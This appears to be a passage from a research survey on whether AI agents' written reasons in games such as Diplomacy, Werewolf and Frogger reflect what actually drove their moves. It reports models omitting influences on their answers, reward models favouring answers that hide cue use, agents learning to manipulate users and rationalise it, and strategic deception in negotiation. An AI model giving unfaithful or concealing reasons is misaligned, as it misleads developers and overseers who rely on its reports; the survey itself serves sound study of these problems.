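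Calling an omission unfaithful rather than incomplete makes little difference to a developer. If an agent keeps attacking partly because of a line in its instructions, as in Duffy and colleagues' experiment, a diary that omits the line helps the developer find that cause no more than a false diary would.

Models can also fail to report an influence that is in their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the researchers wrote a hint into the beginning of a model's private reasoning, so that it looked like the model's own thought. The hint led models to leave out things they would normally have included in their answers. As the title suggests, the models didn't admit this when asked about it. (A model can also learn during training to use a hint without mentioning it, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found in arithmetic problems.)

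Models often produce two accounts of a decision, private reasoning followed by an explanation for the reader. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, looked for mismatches between them. They found cases where the model gave a different answer from the one its reasoning had reached, and others where the answers matched but the model admitted in its private reasoning that it was guessing, then presented a confident derivation. The two smallest models contradicted their own private answer more than 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues counted only cases in which a change to the prompt had changed the model's answer, so this doesn't conflict with Wang's figure of about 1%. They also found that models asked to keep their responses short cut mostly the private reasoning and mentioned the influences on their answers less often. A developer who limits the length of an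 agent's diary to save money could therefore lose some of its most useful parts.

### Cutting and swapping the reasoning

The second method comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took a model's reasoning about a multiple-choice question, cut it off after each sentence, and made the model answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably didn't affect that answer. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. A model that uses its reasoning should often change its answer.

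The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, possibly because the model could answer them without writing anything down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* takes its title from the same pattern, in which written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. For games, this suggests that an agent's reasons for an obvious move deserve less trust than its reasons for a difficult one.

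Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after its conclusion is fixed, can still be faithful, since the model may accurately describe how it reached that conclusion. But the test gives us no reason to believe the description.

More recently, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to an agent, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which moves around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model eventually announced a decision in words, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). This suggests that the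 model was still choosing its move during the first half of its reasoning, and that much of the second half was post hoc.

The researchers also gave the model one position together with reasoning it had written about another. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the given position. Even adding a single sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct usually made the model switch to it. The model always switched when the move it would otherwise have chosen had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

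*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found something similar with agents that manage files. In one test, an opening description gave a file's status as locked or unlocked, and a later event reversed it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated description. In 17 pairs of cases it moved the file that was now locked, and in 4 it moved the one that was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with different reasoning, its action mostly followed the replacement.

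So the written reasoning often does help to produce the action, but this doesn't mean that every part of it matters. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. Models playing this game write out sequences such as "if I go here, the opponent goes there, and then I…" Chen and colleagues removed parts of the reasoning from three models and had each choose a move again.

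Removing the final statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Removing everything about the chosen move as well changed it in 32% to 60%, depending on the model. Removing everything about the rejected move the model had discussed most instead changed it in at most 1.2%. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back the deeper lookahead as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

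The models wrote out analysis several moves deep, but they chose almost as if they had looked only one move ahead. However, deleting every paragraph about a move also deletes its name, so the model may have switched partly because that move no longer appeared among the candidates. This wouldn't explain why the deeper analysis made so little difference. If the result carries over to Diplomacy, an agent might write that Italian support now will lead to Venice in autumn and Rome the year after, even though only the first step affected its choice.

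These experiments provide little evidence about the most capable models of late 2026. Researchers need the full text of a model's reasoning to edit it, but companies often provide only a summary. In Chen and colleagues' tournament, the researchers could read the complete reasoning of only 14 of the 27 models.

### Suspicions and votes in Werewolf

In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, the most natural reason for a vote is a belief about who the werewolves are. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether such beliefs guided agents' actions. Nine copies of a DeepSeek model played the game, three as werewolves. The good side included a witch, who can poison one player.

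A separate program kept track of how likely each player was to hold each role, from the point of view of each agent. After a public claim, a vote or a death, it adjusted the log-odds of a role by

Δ = w · d · c

where *w* is the weight of that type of evidence, *d* is the direction in which it points, and *c* is how credible the observer considers its source. If *p* is the probability of a role, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). For example, suppose an agent gives a player a 30% chance of being a werewolf and new evidence adds 0.8 to the log-odds (an invented figure). The chance rises to about 49%.

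The agents saw a summary of these beliefs in some games but not in others.

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Good side won | Actions that matched the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |

The first and last rows used the same 200 random starting points. The good side won 58 of these only when everybody saw the beliefs and 21 only when nobody did, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The witch also became more careful with her poison. She used it in 29 games and hit a good player 22 times when nobody saw the beliefs, compared with 11 games and 4 hits on good players when everybody did.

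The other rows don't fit the obvious explanation that the beliefs helped the good side find the werewolves. The good side gained more when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only the good side did. When everybody saw them, only about one action in five matched the top suspect.

Werewolves know who their teammates are, so their top suspect is usually a teammate, whom they have good reason not to attack. This probably explains the 9.2% in the third row, and it lowers the average in the fourth. The 37% for the good side alone is a fairer measure of how closely players followed the program, though it can still miss cases where an agent uses a belief without targeting its top suspect, for instance by ruling somebody out.

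Gao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved. In the games without beliefs, the prompt was still structured as if it contained them, which may have handicapped those agents. The belief section may also have changed how the agents behaved regardless of its contents. The researchers propose a control that keeps the section but shuffles its contents. If shuffled beliefs helped just as much, a vote that agreed with the beliefs would be no evidence of why the agent voted that way. When the researchers told agents more forcefully to act on the top suspect, matching actions rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side won slightly less often, though with 80 games per version this could be chance.

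The beliefs in this audit came from a program, so an agent that ignored them wasn't contradicting itself. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) instead asked the agents for their own suspicions. After each public message, its software copied every agent's conversation and questioned the copy, which kept the questions and answers out of the game. In 30 games, non-Mafia agents voted for the top suspect they had named just before the vote 86.3% of the time. Random choices would have matched 23.5% of the time.

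The exceptions are useful for finding faults. In one game, an agent called Gray reported that Logan was Mafia and Bailey was a villager, then voted against Bailey. But the high rate of agreement doesn't show that suspicion caused the votes. The same model answered two similar questions about the same conversation, and whatever inclined it to name a player could also have inclined it to vote for that player. The reports were also unstable. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same questions five times at each of nine saved points, 46.7% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly for introductions and night actions.

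### From bets to messages

Poker provides only partial evidence about messages. Wang's agents could not talk to one another, and they chose from a handful of actions. A bet can mislead opponents, as a bluff does, but the rule in the experiment compared two numbers regardless of what anyone else would think.

A message works by influencing what its recipient thinks, so the reasons for sending it have to include a prediction about the recipient. Austria asked Italy for support because it expected Italy to agree. No formula like pot odds determines which message Austria should have sent, and Austria could have worded the same request in thousands of ways. Somebody even has to interpret the message to check that it carries out the agent's conclusion, which is the same problem that produced the false contradictions in poker.

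Existing experiments with messages mostly measure their effects. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) recorded a model's suspicions before and after it read an accusation in Werewolf. The model generally became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser, especially if it already trusted the accuser, and even when the accuser was on the werewolves' side. Karpov and colleagues replaced an agent's statement at a saved point with 19 alternatives and played each version to the end. At one point, the Mafia won after the original statement, but the villagers won in 3 of the 20 versions. Each version was played only once, so luck may explain the difference. These methods can show a message's effects, but to find out why an agent sent it, we have to change what came before it.

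We can adapt Wang's method to Austria's request. Before writing, the agent would fill in labelled lines such as these (with invented numbers):

- Chance that Italy gives support if asked: 0.8
- Chance that Italy gives support if not asked: 0.3
- Purpose: keep the Italian army in Tyrolia, away from Venice
- Decision: ask for support into Bohemia

The decision would come from a fixed list that also included proposing a truce, giving a warning and saying nothing. To test the step from conclusion to message, a second model would see only the finished message and pick the decision on the list that best matched it. To test the step from reasoning to conclusion, we would check whether the decision served the stated purpose, given the stated chances. We could also check those chances by replaying Italy's turn many times with and without the message.

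An agent could pass all of this with made-up reasons, so the test also needs interventions. We could edit the agent's reasoning to say that the army in Tyrolia cannot reach Venice in time, which would make keeping the army there pointless, and have the agent write its message again. If it still made the same request, the stated purpose probably wasn't needed to produce the request. As with any replay, we would need many runs, along with neutral edits for comparison. We could also change something unrelated to the position, such as the order of the list, and see whether the agent's choice changed without the agent mentioning that influence in its reasons.

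The Diplomacy test has a difficulty that the poker test doesn't, because Austria might send the same request whether it wanted to trap the Italian army or build an alliance. Cicero, playing England, did something like this when it sent Russia an identical message under a friendly plan and a hostile one. If we replaced the trap with the alliance in Austria's reasoning and the message stayed the same, we might wrongly conclude that Austria's purpose didn't matter. We would also have to try a version in which Austria wanted neither, and check whether its fleet still went to Venice.

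## Rationalisation in agents trained by reinforcement learning

We can only edit an agent's reasoning if the agent writes it down, and many agents trained by reinforcement learning don't. For example, the Diplomacy networks that Anthony and colleagues trained output only orders. To explain why such an agent attacked Venice, another program has to write the explanation. One early approach used reasons given by people who had played the same game.

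### Borrowed reasons in Frogger

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, tried this with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river with floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers wrote a grammar that produces similar sentences and used it to label situations in the game. They then trained a neural network, of a kind used at the time for machine translation, to take a move and the board before and after it and produce a sentence giving a reason for the move.

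On new examples, the network gave the same kind of reason that the grammar assigned to the situation between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always giving the most common kind would have matched the grammar about 17% to 20% of the time. Nobody compared the network's sentences with what had led an agent to move, and the paper says that the sentences "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process."

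People liked these rationalisations anyway. Fifty-three adults imagined being trapped under a dome while robots fetched their food, and watched three robots make the same moves. One robot gave reasons in the network's style, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numerical values. The robot that gave reasons received the most first places, and the one that displayed values received the most last places. If the robots chose their moves by those values, as agents of this type usually do, only the robot that displayed them reported the basis of its decisions.

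Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, which collected over 2,000 remarks from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. The researchers trained two versions of the network, one that saw the whole board and one that saw only the 7-by-7 area around the frog. Another 128 people rated the generated reasons and preferred them to remarks picked at random from the collection, but not to the best human remarks. One statement they rated was that the reason "helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." However, humans made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent's policy to understand.

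When 65 more people compared the two versions directly, 48 said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other. Many thought the agent in the whole-board version planned further ahead. Ehsan and colleagues had found, however, that a learning agent plays Frogger well when it sees only a small area around the frog. If such an agent's reason mentioned a distant log, it would describe something the agent couldn't see, and these results suggest that people would have preferred that reason.

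The sentences can't tell a listener anything about the policy because they depend only on the board and the move. Suppose one agent steps right to avoid a truck, and another steps right because training happened to leave it with a habit of doing so. In the same position, the network would write the same sentence for both. Likewise, a network trained on human commentary about Diplomacy would probably say that Austria took Venice because the city was empty, whatever the agent had calculated. (Ehsan and colleagues were open about this. They wanted quick, natural communication with people who work alongside robots, and suggested adding other methods when somebody needs a deeper explanation.)

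### Explanations fitted to the agent's behaviour

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, also wrote explanations for agents that can't speak, but they first studied how each agent behaves. Their method has three steps:

1. Record what the agent does in many situations, and fit a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a series of questions about the situation that ends in an action. Let the tree play too, find out what the agent would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and fit it again with these added.
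2. To explain a move, follow the tree from its first question to the action, and keep the questions and answers along the way.
3. Give this path to a language model, with a description of the environment and some examples, and ask it to explain the move.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a more complicated one. Saulières lists 34 works that fit surrogates to reinforcement-learning policies, and half of them use decision trees.

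Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the agents' rules themselves, so they knew the correct explanations. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, and others explored every room first. The most informative test used situations in which both types would make the same move. When the agent was an explorer, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of these cases if given the path from the tree. Without the path, it never did, even when given a sample of the agent's past behaviour. Instead, it explained the moves as attempts to clear rubble and treat victims. Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, and even with the path, GPT-4 named the explorer's exact goal just 35% of the time.

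The explanations also helped people predict the agent's next move. In a study with 29 participants, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on samples of past behaviour. This suggests that the sample-based explanations made people's predictions worse. Yet when participants compared the two kinds of explanation, they didn't significantly prefer the one that helped them more. Some said in interviews that an explanation didn't fit this agent but would have been valid for a different one. Participants also couldn't reliably spot invented facts.

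A surrogate can still be wrong about what causes the agent's moves. A tree fitted to a Diplomacy agent might split on whether Venice is empty, while the agent's network responds to how far away the Italian fleets are. The tree would predict the agent's moves well as long as the two were correlated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee an account of the real decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. We can at least check a surrogate by testing its predictions in new positions, whereas the Frogger sentences make no predictions that the agent's behaviour could contradict.

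### What reward does to stated reasons

A language model can write its own reasons, and we might hope that training it to win would also teach it to give the real ones. The argument against this goes as follows:

1. The reward depends on the outcome, such as who wins, and not on whether the agent's reasons are true.
2. If a different reason would have led to the same reward, training doesn't favour the true one.
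3. If people or other models score the reasons, training favours reasons they like.
4. Training for reward therefore doesn't, by itself, produce faithful reasons.

We can see how this works in a common training method, in which the agent attempts the same situation *x* several times. If attempt *g* earns a reward of R_g and the average is R̄, the attempt's advantage is

A_g = R_g − R̄

and the training step changes the network in the direction

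(1/G) Σ A_g · ∇ log π(τ_g | x)

Here G is the number of attempts, τ_g is everything the agent wrote and did in attempt *g*, and ∇ log π(τ_g | x) is the change that would make τ_g more likely.

Suppose the agent plays Austria four times from the same position. In two attempts it takes Venice and wins, and in the other two it stays at home and loses. The advantage is 0.5 for each win and −0.5 for each loss. In one winning attempt, the agent writes in its diary that Venice was empty, and in the other, that Italy had been rude. Training reinforces both diaries equally, since both came before a win. Similarly, a poker agent that contradicts its own arithmetic still gets its full reward if it wins the hand.

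If all four attempts win, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the reward. Its text can still change because developers usually add terms to the training objective that keep the model close to its original version or encourage varied output. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when these terms dominate the training of agents on tasks with many steps. The agents' reasoning drifted towards templates that varied in wording but fitted any situation equally well. In Diplomacy, such an agent might write in its diary every turn, in different words, that it must balance expansion against its alliances.

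The usual way to monitor reasoning during training misses this problem. Developers track entropy, which measures how varied the text is, but

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

where H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z, H(Z | X) is its variety within a single situation X, and I(X; Z) is how much the reasoning reveals about which situation produced it. H(Z | X) can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore took the reasoning from a batch of, say, 64 situations and used the model's own probabilities to match each text to its situation. If the text is all template, this succeeds only one time in 64. A related measure had a correlation of 0.39 with the agents' final performance, while entropy had a slightly negative one. Training only on situations where the agent's attempts earned different rewards improved both the reasoning and the results.

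An earlier paper, *RAGEN* (2025), found that reasoning gradually decayed over training in tasks with many steps if only the final outcome was rewarded. Most of the games discussed here are like this, with a single result after dozens of messages and moves.

Scoring the text itself creates a different problem. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that a human judge or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) has only the agent's text to go on, and so can't tell whether an explanation matches the decision process. In one experiment, the prompt contained a helpful cue and discouraged its use. On average, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that didn't mention using the cue, so training on these scores would reward agents for hiding that they had used it.

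The effect can also extend to an agent's private reasoning. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models that learned to manipulate easily influenced users and began to justify this in their reasoning. The paper compares this to motivated reasoning in people. In a game with negotiation, the other players in effect score an agent's messages, because a reason that persuades Italy to support Austria helps Austria win.

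### When the agent needs its reasoning

This argument is weakest in assuming that a different reason would have led to the same reward. If an agent can find a good move only by working it out in writing, bad reasoning leads to bad moves and lost games, so training would favour reasoning that contains real information about the position.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 reasoning tasks, including geometry, sudoku and operations on matrices. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with rewards for correct answers only. As in Lanham and colleagues' test, they cut the reasoning off early, here after each token *k*, and looked up the probability p_k that the model would then give its eventual answer. They compared this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning of T tokens:

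CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k ‖ p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero and the reasoning has made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 bits.

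They also measured whether someone else could follow the reasoning. They deleted the answer from it and had GPT-4o-mini answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question together. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two answers matched.

During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues then trained the model again to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model that reasoned finished about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it finished about 18 points more accurate.

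The objection is therefore right about some tasks. When the model needed its reasoning, that reasoning tended to influence the answer, but training also improved accuracy on many tasks without making the model use what it wrote. We can't assume that a game like Diplomacy requires written reasoning. DipLLM plays the no-press version well while writing nothing except orders, so a model could probably learn a good deal of Diplomacy without relying on its diary. Planning an elaborate deception in the full-press game might be harder without notes.

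Even reasoning that an agent needs may leave out other influences, such as an instruction to be aggressive. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training models for correct answers makes them more likely at first to acknowledge the hints they use, but the improvement levels off. When training leads a model to exploit a flaw in the scoring more often, the model doesn't become more likely to mention the flaw.

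### Reasons for speaking up

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a decision closer to those in a negotiation game. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The conversations were synthetic, and the model had something useful to contribute at about 13% of the points. Useful contributions fell into five types, such as correcting a factual error or supplying data, so the researchers knew the correct reason for speaking.

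They trained the model with two different rewards. The first gave one point for a correct decision. The second was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where *correct* is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and *dep* is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. A correct decision that depended on the reasoning was therefore worth 1.3 points.

GPT-5 then read the reasoning and identified which of the five reasons the model had given for speaking. The original model gave the correct reason 37.8% of the time. This rose to 42.5% with the first reward and 47.4% with the second.

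This doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations became more faithful, because they were compared with the correct reason, not the model's own. A model could decide for other reasons and still describe the conversation accurately. The labels were also unreliable. Two people who sorted the same 120 texts agreed on only 38.3% of them (kappa 0.21), so the differences between the models may be partly noise.

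Mendi and Bent looked for the model's own reason with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They focused on cases where the stated reason differed from the correct one. After the original model had finished reasoning, its activity matched the stated reason in 40.4% of these cases and the correct one in 20.2%. But the model had already written the stated reason by then, so the probe may have just picked up that text. Before the reasoning began, the activity matched the stated reason in 25.8% of cases and the correct one in 34.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

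They conclude that the rise in correct reasons isn't evidence of greater faithfulness. The test was fairly weak, with fewer than 90 cases for each model, and one result doesn't fully fit that conclusion. In the model trained only for correct decisions, the activity before any reasoning already matched the stated reason in 51.2% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the correct reason. A gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

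The probes gave clearer results for the decision itself. Mendi and Bent scored them by how often they ranked a case where the model spoke above one where it stayed silent. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Before the original model reasoned, the score was 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 from a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The score was still about that low three-quarters of the way through the reasoning but rose to 0.976 by the end, which suggests the model hadn't decided in advance. By contrast, when Mendi and Bent trained a version to answer without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the prompt.

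They also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting off the second half changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format, since this model tends to speak almost every time without its usual reasoning. The 12.6 percentage point difference is an estimate of how much the content of the first half contributed. The table gives the same estimate for three training runs with each reward.

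| Model | Stated reason was correct | Effect of the reasoning's content, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.8% | 12.6 |
| Rewarded for correct decisions | 42.5% | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Also rewarded for depending on its reasoning | 47.4% | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

None of the trained models relied on the content of its reasoning more than the original model did, including those trained with a bonus meant to encourage this. Mendi and Bent think the bonus failed because a model could earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

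The training also didn't produce better decisions. In about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts, all the attempts earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero. Other settings cut this share to about 3 in 16, but the decisions still didn't improve.

### Citations that follow the wording

A citation is a very short stated reason, because it names the source of a claim. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had built from it by reinforcement learning.

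Each model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for every sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in the answer, added them to a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the base model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still among the passages.

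The table shows how often this trick moved the citation.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On questions based on Wikipedia (the first three rows), the base model's citation moved in roughly one in seven or eight cases, and the trained agents did about the same. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan estimate they would probably have detected a change of seven points or more but could have missed a smaller one.

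This is what we would expect if the reward never depended on the citation. However, the agents had learned to search for their own sources but here had to use five fixed passages, so they may cite differently in normal use. Their training also differed from the base model's in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, that a model that cites the passage once it contains the four words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

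### Invented reasons in people

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. GPT-4's preference for the first message in the prison game was a similar bias.

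In experiments on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

Ehsan and colleagues used human rationalisation to justify their approach. They argued that people often make up reasons when pressed, yet others accept these reasons as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. This is reasonable for people. Even if a speaker is guessing at the reasons for their own choice, they are a human guessing what moves a human mind, and the listener has a human mind too. The Frogger sentences came from people, but they described an agent that had learned a table of values by trial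 and error.

The comparison is closer for language models, which learned to give reasons from human writing, but it's still limited. The shoppers and the people with the photographs explained their choices after making them, whereas a language model often writes its reasoning first. The experiments with edited reasoning show that this text can then help determine the choice. Researchers can also rerun a model as often as they like, with different reasoning and no memory of its first choice, which they can't do with a shopper.

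### Rewarding faithful reasoning directly

If rewards for winning don't make reasoning faithful, developers could try to reward faithfulness itself. They would first have to choose a measure, and researchers define faithfulness in different ways. *FaithRL* (2026) raised the share of "faithful" reasoning steps from 51.4% to 82.5%, while standard training brought no meaningful improvement. But it counted a step as faithful if the evidence supported it, which doesn't show that the step influenced the answer.

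Yu and colleagues rewarded their model for causal importance, using

reward = correctness + β · CIR

With β set to 1, the reasoning became more causally important and easier for another model to follow, while accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding sufficiency instead improved both measures too. A model could have scored well on sufficiency just by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed any paraphrases of the question.

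This looks much better than the failed bonus in *Why2Speak*, perhaps because a matrix puzzle has intermediate steps that lead to the answer, while a decision to speak or stay silent may not. But Yu and colleagues also measured dependence by cutting the reasoning short, without comparing the result with neutral filler, so part of their gain in causal importance could reflect the format. The gain in sufficiency is harder to explain that way, because filler wouldn't help another model find the answer.

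Others have found that training for faithful reasoning conflicts with training for correct answers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a model improved when rewarded for faithfulness alone or for correctness alone. With the two rewards added together, correctness stopped improving and faithfulness rose more slowly. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that training models that reason about images to answer correctly often made their reasoning less faithful. Rewarding only correct answers that agreed with the reasoning helped keep the two consistent, but the training then collapsed onto shortcuts.

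Developers can also train the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where their model's reasoning had ended up with almost no influence, using examples written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. With enough examples, final accuracy was also higher, at 50% to 63% instead of about 30%.

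Records of expert games are the obvious source of examples for Diplomacy, but they contain orders and messages without the players' private reasoning. A developer could ask a language model to write the reasoning that led to each expert's orders. This would be post-hoc rationalisation by design, because the model would be given the orders before writing the reasoning.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer affects such reasoning. One of their measures counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. Another estimates how much easier the answer is to predict after reading it. The third compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

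average over tokens of [ H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far) ]

A high value means that knowing the answer steers the writing throughout, even if the answer never appears.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. This reduced the overlap in words but increased the third measure, so the text looked more like an independent argument while depending more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. They had more success when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", then followed it. This lowered all three measures, and models trained on the resulting text scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on text from models told to hide the answer.

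## Explanations given to other players

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Italy asks Austria why it wants support for a move into Bohemia. Austria's answer will affect what Italy does this turn, so choosing the answer is part of playing the game. A strong agent will pick the answer that helps it most. Whether that answer can also be true, and whether Italy should believe it, depends mostly on how much the two players' goals overlap.

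### When a listener can believe a reason

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, so the sender can say anything. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think economists are wrong when they assume either that such talk leads to good outcomes or that nobody should believe it.

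To see why, suppose Austria has already chosen its plan, for reasons Italy can't see. Austria tells Italy what the plan is, and Italy then either supports the move into Bohemia or brings its army home. The table gives invented payoffs, with Austria's first.

| Austria's plan | Italy gives support | Italy's army goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bohemia, leave Venice alone | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Stay in Vienna | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
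| Take Bohemia and Venice | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

First, suppose Italy knows that Austria will either take Bohemia and leave Venice alone or stay in Vienna. If Austria is going to Bohemia, it gets support and 3 points by telling the truth, while a lie would send Italy home and leave Austria with 1. If Austria is staying in Vienna, it gets 2 points by telling the truth and 1 by lying. Austria has no reason to lie in either case, so Italy can believe it.

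Now suppose that Austria will certainly attack Bohemia and may also take Venice. Italy thinks Austria is equally likely to take Venice or leave it alone. If Italy believed the message "I will leave Venice alone", an Austria that planned to take Venice would send it too, because it would then get 4 points instead of 1. Both kinds of Austria send the same message, so Italy learns nothing from it. Support is then worth an average of 1.5 points to Italy and going home is worth 2, so Italy goes home. Because Austria cannot show that it is honest, an honest Austria gets 1 point instead of 3, and Italy gets 2 instead of 3.

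(Italy would give support if it thought the chance of a friendly plan was above two thirds, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. But that would be because of what it already believed about Austria, and the message would still add nothing.)

This outcome is called a babbling equilibrium. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as one in which the sender's strategy doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's doesn't depend on the message. Babbling is possible even between friends. If Italy ignores everything Austria says, Austria gains nothing by choosing its words carefully, and if Austria's words are careless, Italy has no reason to listen. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found this in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version of Werewolf with one night and one discussion, where the equilibrium players would reach without talking still holds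 if they all ignore the discussion.

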